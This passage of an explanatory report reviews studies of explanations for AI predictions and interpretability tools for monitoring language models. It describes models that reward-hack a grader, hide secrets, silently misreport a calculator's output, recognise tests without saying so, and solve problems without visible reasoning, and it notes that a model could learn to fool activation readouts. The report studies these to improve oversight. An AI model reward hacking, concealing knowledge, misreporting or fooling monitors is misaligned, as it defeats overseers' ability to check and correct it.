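*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) also tested prediction, with a harder task. The network detected 20 kinds of object in photographs, and 64 people predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each one, all participants saw 12 training images with similar embeddings. Half of the participants also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that counted for or against a label. Participants with heat maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045).

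Because everyone saw the similar images, we can't tell from this experiment how much they helped. They were not enough, though, since guessing would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right. One reason may be how the team chose the images. Each set contained six images in which the network had found the animal, three in which it had missed it and three in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Because this mix never changed, participants could learn nothing about the new photograph by counting the network's successes, whereas Glasgow and colleagues' participants seem to have relied on such a count.

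Prediction has the best evidence of the three abilities, because Glasgow and colleagues compared people's predictions with and without seeing the neighbours and found a clear difference. But the study used only one classifier and 40 photographs, and a rule that doesn't use neighbours does nearly as well.

### Doubting a wrong answer

Doctors are a better test of judgement, because they know the subject but do not always know the right answer at a glance. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh and colleagues (2021) worked with 11 physicians and three final-year medical students. Their neural network sorted electrical traces of single heartbeats into normal beats and three kinds of irregular beat. It classified 98.3% of test beats correctly, but most test beats were normal. On two of the irregular kinds, it was right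 only about 70% of the time.

The team built a display of the 50 training beats whose embeddings were closest to the new beat's. A bar chart counted their labels, and a row of coloured dots showed them in order of similarity. When a participant selected some of the dots, the display overlaid the traces of those beats. The model's grouping was consistent if the traces nearly coincided, but not if they formed a tangle.

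Each participant also used a second display, which showed the predicted label, its probability and the parts of the trace that mattered most according to LIME. The order of the two displays was random. A third round, always last, showed the neighbours with an editor that let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen any part of the beat and watch the neighbours change. Each round had 12 beats, and the model's prediction was correct for eight and wrong for four. The team counted how often participants agreed with the model.

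| Display | Agreed with correct predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted stretches and probability | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

When shown the highlighted stretches, participants accepted wrong predictions more often than correct ones. When shown neighbours, they accepted on average about one fewer of the four wrong predictions, without accepting fewer correct ones. Participants often asked for more information about the signal or the patient before deciding, rather than rejecting a wrong prediction. That may be enough for a reviewer, since requesting another test can stop an error even though it doesn't yet provide the right diagnosis.

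Suresh and colleagues asked participants to think aloud. Ten of the 14 described what the neighbours had in common in clinical terms, such as the width of a spike or the presence of a P-wave, a small bump before the main beat. All of them gave the prediction less weight when the overlaid traces varied a lot. In one case, most neighbours were normal and a minority were irregular. A participant noticed that the normal ones had a P-wave, while the new beat and the irregular ones did not, and correctly sided with the minority. A probability of 60% would have conveyed the same doubt without revealing this difference between the beats.

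When shown the highlighted stretches, seven participants leaned towards the right answer and then reasoned their way out of it. One began to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had labelled it normal, and found features that seemed to justify the label. Others could not work out what a highlighted stretch meant, for example whether its height or its width mattered.

Seeing the neighbours also led participants to question the data. Some training beats looked almost identical but had different labels, probably because the people who labelled them had also seen the beats before and after. Several participants asked how the beats had been labelled. Neighbours could also be strange because one kind of irregular beat made up only 2.7% of the training data, so the model had too few examples of it to retrieve. Participants did not guess this cause, but readily understood it once the researchers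 explained it.

Ten participants used the editor to test ideas. One suspected that the model had called a beat irregular because it was narrow, so they stretched it. The neighbours turned normal, and the participant became more confident in the original prediction. That confidence is only partly justified. The edit confirmed a guess about what the model responds to, but a model can respond to width exactly as a doctor expects and still be wrong about the patient. Other participants made small changes to see whether the label was stable, and one lost trust in the model's ability to tell two kinds of beat apart when it switched quickly between them. There is no sign in the agreement figures that the editor helped people reject more errors than the neighbours alone did.

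This evidence is encouraging, but the experiment was very small. Fourteen people each judged four wrong predictions per display, which gives 56 judgements for each display, and the team reports no significance test. The participants came from the researchers' own personal and professional networks. No round showed the prediction alone, so the highlighted stretches may have made judgement worse rather than the neighbours making it better. The neighbour display also showed the most common label among the 50 neighbours as its prediction, while the other display showed the network's own answer, so wrong predictions may have been easier to spot in one display than in the other.

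The result was less favourable for pictures of everyday objects. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, showed 163 people 24 photographs that a network had mislabelled and eight correctly labelled ones as attention checks. Each mislabelled photograph came with a similar training image meant to explain the label. For half of them, boxes also marked the part of the photograph that had mattered most to the network and the matching part of the training image. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

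Most of the errors were obvious, with average ratings below 2, and the box made no general difference to their ratings. Kenny and colleagues then looked separately at the photographs that people found ambiguous. One showed a pie decorated with lemons, which the network labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets of photographs, the average rating of these errors was 2.83 with the example alone and 3.04 with the box added. The team sees this as better calibration, because the box drew attention to a lemon that really was in the picture. The team also raises a less welcome reading, that the box made wrong labels look more acceptable.

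Neither reading has much support. The team separated out the ambiguous photographs after seeing the ratings, and the difference is significant (p = 0.036) only in a test for a change in one direction. Every participant saw an example with every error, so the experiment can't show whether examples by themselves make errors easier or harder to spot.

The evidence that seeing neighbours improves people's judgement therefore comes mostly from the heartbeat study. Its result is large enough to take seriously, but a few different heartbeats or participants could have changed it considerably.

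### Better decisions, or more deference?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured final decisions in a much larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with and without help from AI. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The main figures in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match those in the preprint.

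Members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Each saw 12 photographs, of which the model got exactly ten right. Xu and colleagues assigned every participant to one of four kinds of help:

- the model's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation;
- a heat map of the regions that contributed to the prediction;
- three similar images from the training data;
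- a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

The team retrieved the similar images by the cosine distance between embeddings, so they were neighbours in the sense used here. But it retrieved only images with the predicted label, two with the patient's skin tone and one with the opposite tone. If the model mistook a mole for melanoma, the participant saw three images of melanoma, and their labels could not reveal the mistake. The experiment therefore tested neighbours as supporting evidence for a prediction, not as a warning that it might be wrong.

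The written explanations had a different weakness. GPT-4V received the other model's diagnosis and wrote a justification for it, whether or not it was correct. An explanation written this way can describe the photograph accurately without revealing anything about how the other model reached its diagnosis.

The public got 69.7% of the photographs right without help and 75.8% with help. The next table breaks down this change, in percentage points, by the kind of help and whether the model was right.

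| Help | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People who saw similar images gained 2.3 points more than the prediction-only group when the model was right, but lost 2.4 points more when it was wrong, so the images did not help them tell good predictions from bad ones. Across all four kinds of help, the more a display helped with correct predictions, the more it hurt with wrong ones. We would expect this if explanations mainly make people more likely to follow the model. Researchers call it *overreliance* when people accept wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided.

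The gap between similar images and the prediction alone is small, and Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the kinds of help. But they found a significantly larger loss from wrong predictions with written explanations than with the prediction alone.

The overall gain depends heavily on how good the model is. If the model is right in a share p of cases, the average change in accuracy is

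Δ = p Δ_right + (1 − p) Δ_wrong.

For similar images and ten correct predictions out of 12, this gives (10 × 10.9 − 2 × 17.0) / 12, or about 6.3 points, as in the table. If people reacted in the same way to a model that was right only 61% of the time, they would gain nothing on average, and with a worse model they would do better alone. In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's authors, says that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps, and that people improved on average because the models were very good. People's average accuracy can therefore rise even when they become worse at catching the model's errors.

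### Were the doctors harder to mislead?

The physicians had a harder task, typing in up to three possible diagnoses with auto-completion from a list of 445 skin diseases. The model was right in about 79% of their cases. Without help, their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time, and help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points), with similar images and heat maps in between. The difference between the best and worst kinds of help was not significant (p = 0.268), so it doesn't show that explanations harm doctors, nor does it support the idea that neighbours help them.

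Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the physicians resisted the model's errors. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy could not fall much. Each saw about two or three wrong predictions and, at that rate, would have diagnosed an average of only 0.3 of those cases correctly without help. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the model would also have lost no accuracy, even though the study was looking for this kind of deference.

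A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task supports the conclusion better. Students were more likely than physicians to be right only when the model was right (p = 0.037), and so were participants with less expertise in skin disease. The measure is coarse, because people counted as deferential if they misdiagnosed every case the model got wrong. Each member of the public saw two such cases, and some would have misdiagnosed both without the model's help. The study also found that deferential people had done worse on their own, getting 65.8% of photographs right compared with 72.5% for the rest. This is harder to interpret because people who are worse at the task are more likely to get both cases wrong, whether or not the model influences them.

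The written explanations did have one advantage for physicians, whose confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the text (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). A doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask for a second opinion, even if the explanation has not improved the diagnosis.

The evidence that neighbours help people is weaker for making final decisions than for the other two abilities. Showing similar images raised the public's average score, but so did showing the prediction alone, and nothing in the results suggests that the images helped people catch the model's errors.

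### Reducing overreliance

Overreliance also occurs with explanations other than neighbours and in tasks that don't involve skin images. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. In one, by Bussone and colleagues, primary care physicians diagnosed balance disorders with a computer's help. Those who got a fuller explanation relied on the system too much, even though they knew it could be wrong. In the other, Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake reviews. Highlighted words increased trust in the model's predictions even when the researchers had picked the words at random, so people can respond to the presence of an explanation as well as to its content.

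One remedy is to have people give their own answer before they see the model's. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing half their participants the photograph first and the other half the photograph and the AI's help together. They recommend showing the photograph first, because more people deferred to the AI when its answer came at the start. Among the public, the share who deferred was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but this was not significant after adjusting for other differences between participants. After both rounds of answers, accuracy was about the same in either order. Asking for a person's own view first takes little effort and may help, but this study doesn't establish that it does. It would also have let Glasgow and colleagues' participants decide what a photograph showed before its neighbours could influence them.

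Another remedy is to choose different neighbours. Xu and colleagues suggest that tools for the public might favour similar images over written explanations, since images encourage people to compare rather than accept the model's answer. Their results only partly support this. When the model was wrong, people lost less accuracy with similar images than with text, but they lost least with no explanation. If all three images carry the predicted label, people can do little more than check whether they look like the patient's skin.

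Doctors accepted fewer wrong predictions in the heartbeat study, where the neighbours could have any label, whereas the public accepted more in the skin study, where the neighbours could have only the predicted label. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the labels caused this, but an experiment by Cai and colleagues, which Alqaraawi and colleagues also summarise, suggests that they matter. People thought a sketch-recognition program was more capable when they saw examples from the intended class. Comparisons with other classes did not always have this effect, possibly because they exposed the program's limitations. Lower trust of this kind can help people catch errors. A display meant for oversight should therefore retrieve the nearest examples whatever their labels, and its designers should test it separately on the cases that the model gets wrong.

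## What can the intermediate states of a language model reveal?

The baseball classifier chooses between two labels, so a reviewer can count how many of a photograph's neighbours have the label it chose. A language model instead builds its answer token by token, and the result may be a paragraph that no stored example matches. The paragraph can also go wrong in many ways, such as giving a false date, leaving out a warning, misreporting a calculator's output, or concealing something the model was trained to keep secret.

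There is also far more to inspect in a language model. The baseball classifier turns a whole photograph into one list of numbers for its readout, whereas a language model computes a list for every token at every layer. Llama-2 7B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. For a 200-token answer, it computes 6,400 lists, or about 26 million numbers. Anyone checking the answer has to choose a token and a layer, and then decide what to look for.

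Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it much easier to check. But frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, one of several trends that the UK AI Security Institute describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take about six minutes.

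### Log-probabilities as a sign of doubt

The simplest internal information is the log-probability of each token in the answer. Adding them up gives the log-probability of the whole answer:

log p(answer) = Σ_t log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens).

A reviewer learns most from the probabilities of the tokens that carry an answer's claim. In an invented example, a model answers a question about a composer with "She moved to Graz in 1902", which is seven tokens. It gives "Graz" a probability of 0.30 and every other token 0.95. The average per token (the geometric mean) is 0.81, which is high because the other six tokens raise it. The whole answer has a probability of 0.22, but this drops to 0.08 if the model adds another 20 tokens at 0.95 each, even though the probability of "Graz" stays the same.

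A model also splits an answer's probability among its different wordings. Suppose it gives "1969" a probability of 40%, "In 1969" 35% and "July 1969" 20%. The most likely wording has a probability of only 40%, but the three together give the year 1969 a probability of 95%. An analyst can correct for this by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing, which requires only black-box access.

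Log-probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, not whether it is true, and this more serious problem can't be fixed by any regrouping. If a misconception is common in the training text, the model may repeat it with high probability. But log-probabilities take little compute, and in image classifiers the equivalent score was hard to beat, so a more elaborate method should have to show that it catches errors they miss.

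### Probes that predict wrong answers

A probe for errors takes the activation h of one token at one layer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

For lists of 4,096 numbers, the probe has only 4,097 numbers to learn, the entries of w and the constant b. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data, gives a typical recipe:

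1. Pair each question with a correct answer and with an incorrect one, preferably one that the model itself produced.
2. Run each pair through the model and store the activation of the last token at every layer.
3. Train a separate probe for each layer.
4. Keep the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC on questions set aside for this choice.

A probe can also predict whether an answer will be right before the model generates it. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations taken after the model had processed a general trivia question but before it generated a token. They used models from three open families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. The probes also predicted success on other collections of factual questions, and did better than black-box methods and the models' stated confidence. A system could use such a probe to pass difficult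 questions to a person. But because the probe runs before the answer exists, it can't detect a mistake in the answer, and it gives the same score to right and wrong answers to the same question.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a probe slightly later, 48 tokens into the model's reasoning. (A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times.) Among 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Surface features of the text gave 0.515, barely better than guessing, and a classifier based on the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens gave 0.641. The 95% interval for the difference in AUROC between the probe and the word-based classifier is 0.032 to 0.206, which is wide partly because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong.

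The same paper reports that a language model fine-tuned to judge the visible text predicted correctness better than such simple text classifiers, and concludes that probes on activations do not outperform every model that reads the text. This matters for the case for grey-box access, because anyone who can see the prompt and the reasoning can train such a model without access to activations. Probes have a clearer advantage when the reasoning is hidden or absent, and they take almost no compute to run.

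A probe is less likely to work on a new subject the more that subject differs from the one it was trained on. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reviews the evidence. Marks and Tegmark found in 2024 that one direction in the activations separated true from false statements across several factual domains. Work from 2025 found that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between tasks of different kinds, as if a model represented truth in several separate ways. The results for the trivia probes are consistent with both findings, since those probes were transferred only between kinds of factual question. Someone who wants to catch errors in computer code or legal arguments should therefore train and test a probe on errors of that kind.

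Even on familiar ground, a flexible enough probe can succeed by fitting accidents in the data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, recommend comparing it with a control task, in which the labels are random. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

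If a large probe scores 85% on real labels and 80% on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points. A small probe that scores 78% on real labels and 52% on random ones has a selectivity of 26 points and is much better evidence that the activations carry the property, despite its lower accuracy. Neither result shows that the model uses the information.

### Turning a middle layer into words

A probe answers one question that its builder chose in advance. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, instead shows which tokens an activation points towards. To produce its output, a language model multiplies the last layer's activation by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to an earlier layer ℓ:

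logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ.

The tokens with the highest logits are those the model would rank as most likely if the computation stopped at that layer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B, where the natural continuation is C. The lens may show C entering the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reaching first place at the last layer.

Middle layers need not arrange information in the form that W_U expects, so the lens can produce nonsense from an activation that contains plenty. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix W_ℓ and a list of constants b_ℓ:

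logits_ℓ = W_U (W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

Training adjusts W_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the predictions from layer ℓ as close as possible to the model's final predictions. It needs no labels, because the model's own output is the target. But a lens trained to predict the final answer may skip the intermediate steps, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens does this more than the logit lens.

A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect the last layer, on average, over many prompts and positions. Gurnee and colleagues, who designed it, found it useful for problems that take several steps. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it gave informative words roughly between 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Like the others, it works with single tokens, so a reviewer who sees "photo" can't tell whether it belongs to "photograph" or "photoperiodism".

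Lenses can suggest where in the model an answer changed. If the right name ranks first at layer 20 and a wrong one replaces it by layer 32, a reviewer has a reason to check the answer. But the earlier name may only have been an intermediate step, as when a model represents a country to find its capital.

### Activation Oracles

Researchers can get sentences instead of single tokens by feeding the activation to a language model. Patchscopes does this without any training. The analyst runs the model on a pattern such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with the one under study. The model often continues the pattern by naming what the activation represents. But the model was not trained to interpret inserted activations, so it can lose or distort what they contain. Pan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a language model to answer questions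 about activations, a task they called LatentQA.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more general models of this kind. Each oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model under examination. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the method adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder, after scaling v to the length of h:

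h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The oracle then learns to answer from about a million examples:

- 600,000 ask for the text just before or after the point where the activation came from.
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, for example whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- 64,000 ask about instructions that the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate.

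Training took about 10 hours on one H100 processor for a target with 8 billion weights, and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for a target with 70 billion.

The four main tests used models that researchers had deliberately given something to hide. In three, the oracle had to find a model's secret, and in the fourth it had to identify what kind of harmful advice a model had learned to give. The secrets and the earlier methods for finding them come from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, before researchers taught those models a secret.

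| Task | What the auditor has to find | Result for the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word that the model hints at but never states | 21% correct; best earlier method using internals 4% |
| User gender | The user's gender, which the model's answers assume but it denies knowing | Better than the best earlier method using internals |
| Secret side constraint | An encoded instruction that the model follows but does not reveal | 59% correct; best earlier method using internals 52%; plain prompting did better than the oracle |
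| Harmful advice | The subject on which the model learned to give bad advice | 2 out of 5; about the same as the best earlier method |

The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, the secret side constraint, they did worse than a prompting trick that starts a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's turn and lets the model complete it. The trick doesn't use activations, so a black-box auditor could have found that secret with it.

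The absolute scores are also less impressive than the comparisons. The oracle names the right word on Taboo 21% of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often gives an answer even when it has little evidence, so an auditor who does not already know the word has no simple way to pick out the right answers. On the harmful advice task, the oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. When the prompt was a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the oracle's descriptions could lead an automated auditor to the subject of finance. But a score of 2 means that the auditor identified the subject without noticing that the advice was bad.

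An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the target's input from the activation and then answering from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a serious difficulty in evaluating the method, because anyone with the original text could do the same. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule it out by asking about facts that the text did not contain. They fine-tuned models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle only the activations for a sentence stating a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So the oracles recover some information that only the weights contain, though most of their answers were wrong.

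The oracle may also work out something that the target never did. Anthropic's summary of the research describes a hypothetical target that has registered several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could put the clues together and report the conclusion as the target's own. The wording of a question makes this worse by suggesting what a plausible answer would look like.

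Oracles may not be needed much for everyday errors, since Karvonen and colleagues found in an informal experiment that simple prompting detected invented facts well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes using better conversational training data, activations from several layers and positions at once, and text that the target wrote. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised training task.

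### Natural Language Autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody has a complete answer key for what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the activation itself as the key. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z. Another, the reconstructor, has only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the target, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer under study. Training reduces the average squared error

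L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means that the error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always returned the average.

Starting the verbaliser and the reconstructor as copies of the target produced nonsense, so both were first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It read snippets of text and described what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that helped the reconstructor recover the activations, and raised the FVE to between 0.6 and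 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the text to be true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for one, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The team also tested whether the descriptions revealed properties it already knew from the context. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only a little, as on one classification test where they went from 83% to 86%. These tests show that training improves the descriptions, but not that the task requires activations, because a language model given the whole input would do well on all of them.

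The case studies are better evidence of what the method adds. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The foreign language appeared in the descriptions well before the model began to write in it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the team to look for training examples with a translated prompt and an untranslated answer, and they found some. In another case, the team rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate gradient-based analysis supported this.

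The team also looked for signs that the model represented a conversation as a test without saying so. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They counted 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work, and more than 5% for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its visible text. The rate fell or stayed the same when the team rewrote prompts to be more realistic. These results support using the measure for comparisons, but a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss the relevant passage. On a blackmail scenario, the visible text revealed the model's suspicion more often than the descriptions did.

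Descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Reviewers can check claims about the input by reading it, but they cannot check claims about the model's suspicions or intentions this way, and it is not known whether the same patterns hold for those claims.

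In the most demanding test, an automated auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. A made-up academic paper in its training data listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. With the descriptions and the ability to talk to the model, the auditor could find this root cause without any training data. Features from a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that splits activations into a fixed set of components, did not reliably help. The descriptions helped little with finding more of the model's odd habits, and they gave no benefit when the auditor could search just the part of the training data that contained the made-up paper. The results also depended on the layer, since descriptions from a verbaliser trained at a later layer contained no mention of the grading system. Because the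 auditor was a language model, the test does not show how well people would do with the same descriptions.

This takes a lot of computing. Reinforcement learning for an open model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The verbaliser then writes around 500 tokens for each activation, and the team considers it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A probe could check every token with negligible computation, but only for the property it was trained to detect.

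### Bypass Observation, a permanent window

An analyst applies the methods described so far to a finished model. In *Bypass Observation*, Tong and Yu (2026) propose permanently attaching a readout to chosen layers. The simplest readout works like a logit lens, showing the most likely tokens at each of these layers while the model runs. A more elaborate version would add a separate model that turns these tokens into short summaries. The layers can share one readout, with or without an adjustment for each layer's position, or each can have its own.

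The readout receives the model's activation, but none of its output returns to the model. Written reasoning is different, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Tong and Yu compare written reasoning to a draft and their readout to film subtitles, which can be edited without changing the film. The readout can also be wrong even when it is fluent, as subtitles can.

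The cost depends mostly on the size of the vocabulary. Let d be the length of the activation list and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and count the multiplications needed for one token:

1. The attention part of a standard layer multiplies the list by four matrices of size d × d, which takes 4d² multiplications.
2. The feed-forward part expands the list from d to 4d numbers and shrinks it back, which takes 4d² + 4d² = 8d².
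3. The layer therefore takes about 12d² in total. This leaves out the cost of comparing the token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.
4. A readout over the whole vocabulary multiplies the list by a matrix of size d × V, which takes dV.

The cost of the readout relative to the layer is

ρ ≈ dV / 12d² = V / 12d.

GPT-3 has d = 12,288 and V = 50,257. A readout takes about 618 million multiplications and a layer about 1.81 billion, so ρ is 50,257 / 147,456, or 34%. In smaller models with large vocabularies, ρ is much higher. For Llama-3 8B, with d = 4,096 and V = 128,256, the formula gives 261%. A more exact count of 13d² multiplications per layer gives 241%. Reading every layer would then bring the total arithmetic to more than three times that of the layers alone.

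Tong and Yu suggest several ways to reduce the arithmetic. Reading every eighth layer would cut the figure for Llama-3 8B to about 30%. Replacing the large matrix with the product of two thin ones, with an inner dimension of 64, would cut it to about 4% even with a readout at every layer, but would lose some information. A provider could also switch the readouts on only for audits. Storage is a separate problem, because the full output for 1,000 tokens at all 32 layers would take about 4 billion numbers.

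Nobody has tested the design. Tong and Yu describe their paper as conceptual and analytical, and it reports no experiments on whether the readouts would warn of errors or how often they would raise false alarms. They caution that if training rewarded a model for harmless-looking readouts, the model could learn activations that produce them without behaving any better.

### Who needs the weights?

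Whether these methods count as grey-box depends on who builds them and who uses them. Many require access to the model's weights to build, but people without that access can then use them.

| Method | Person who builds the tool | Person who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Nothing to build | Needs no weights, only the values from the provider |
| Probe | Needs activations and labelled examples, but no weights | Needs activations, but no weights |
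| Logit lens and tuned lens | Needs the output matrix W_U, which is part of the weights | Needs W_U too, unless the provider returns the words |
| Activation Oracle | Needs the weights to train a copy of the target | Needs activations and access to the oracle, but not the target's weights |
| Natural Language Autoencoder | Needs the weights to train two copies | Needs activations and access to the verbaliser, but not the target's weights |
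| Bypass Observation | Needs the weights to attach the readout | Needs neither weights nor activations |

An outside auditor can therefore build a probe independently if the provider supplies activations. With an oracle or an autoencoder, the auditor usually depends on the provider for the tool as well. An oracle or verbaliser is a modified copy of the target, so handing it over would expose most of what the provider wants to protect. The provider would instead have to host the tool and let the auditor send questions, and the auditor would have to trust that the tool works as described.

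An auditor might be able to avoid this dependence by training an open model to interpret a closed model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues cite experiments in which one model interpreted the activations of another. The same body of work found that models explain their own internals better than other models do, which suggests that the open model's descriptions would be less accurate than the closed model's own.

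## What do representations leave hidden?

Someone who can read every number in an embedding may still be wrong about which examples are close to it or how the rest of the model uses it. Even a correct list of neighbours can mislead if the model grouped them by something irrelevant, such as which hospital prepared the tissue slides.

### The nearest neighbour depends on the measure

Suppose that the readout is linear, so that it multiplies the embedding z by a matrix of weights W:

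y = Wz.

Take any invertible matrix D, for example one that stretches some of the axes. Apply it to every embedding, and undo it in the readout:

y = (WD⁻¹)(Dz) = Wz.

The two changes cancel, so the new model gives the same output as the old one for every input, and no black-box test can distinguish them. But the distance between two inputs' representations has changed from ‖z − z′‖ to ‖D(z − z′)‖, which can reorder the neighbours.

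For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, with a query at (0, 0), example A at (1, 0) and example B at (0, 2). A is nearer to the query, at distance 1 rather than 2. If D multiplies the first number by 4, A moves to (4, 0) while B and the query stay where they are, so B becomes nearer. If the readout changes from y = 3z₁ + z₂ to y = 0.75z₁ + z₂ to compensate, A still scores 3 and B still scores 2. If A is a baseball photograph and B a football photograph, the nearest neighbour now contradicts the label "baseball" instead of supporting it, although the model's outputs are unchanged.

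The same rescaling works on the baseball classifier's random forest. Each split in its trees compares one of the 4,096 numbers with a threshold, so multiplying a number and all its thresholds by 4 doesn't change any tree's vote.

The same stretch can also reverse a ranking by cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths. For a query at (1, 1), the similarity is 0.95 to an example at (1, 2) and 0.89 to one at (3, 1). After the stretch, the similarities are 0.976 and 0.987.

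*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that training can leave the similarity between two representations undetermined. It studies recommender models, which learn a list of numbers for each user and each item and multiply the lists to predict what a user will like. Under one common training objective, every rescaling of the axes fits the data equally well, but different rescalings give different similarities between items. In an extreme case, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero. Another objective, which penalises large numbers in the user lists and the item lists separately, does produce unique similarities, but the paper leaves open whether these are the most meaningful ones. The proofs cover linear models and the experiments use simulated data, though Steck and colleagues expect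 deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried the rescaling on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. When D stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, all predictions stayed the same, but the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of images. Larger neighbourhoods were more stable. On average, nearly eight of the ten nearest neighbours remained, so a reviewer who looks at ten examples is less likely to be misled than one who looks at a single example.

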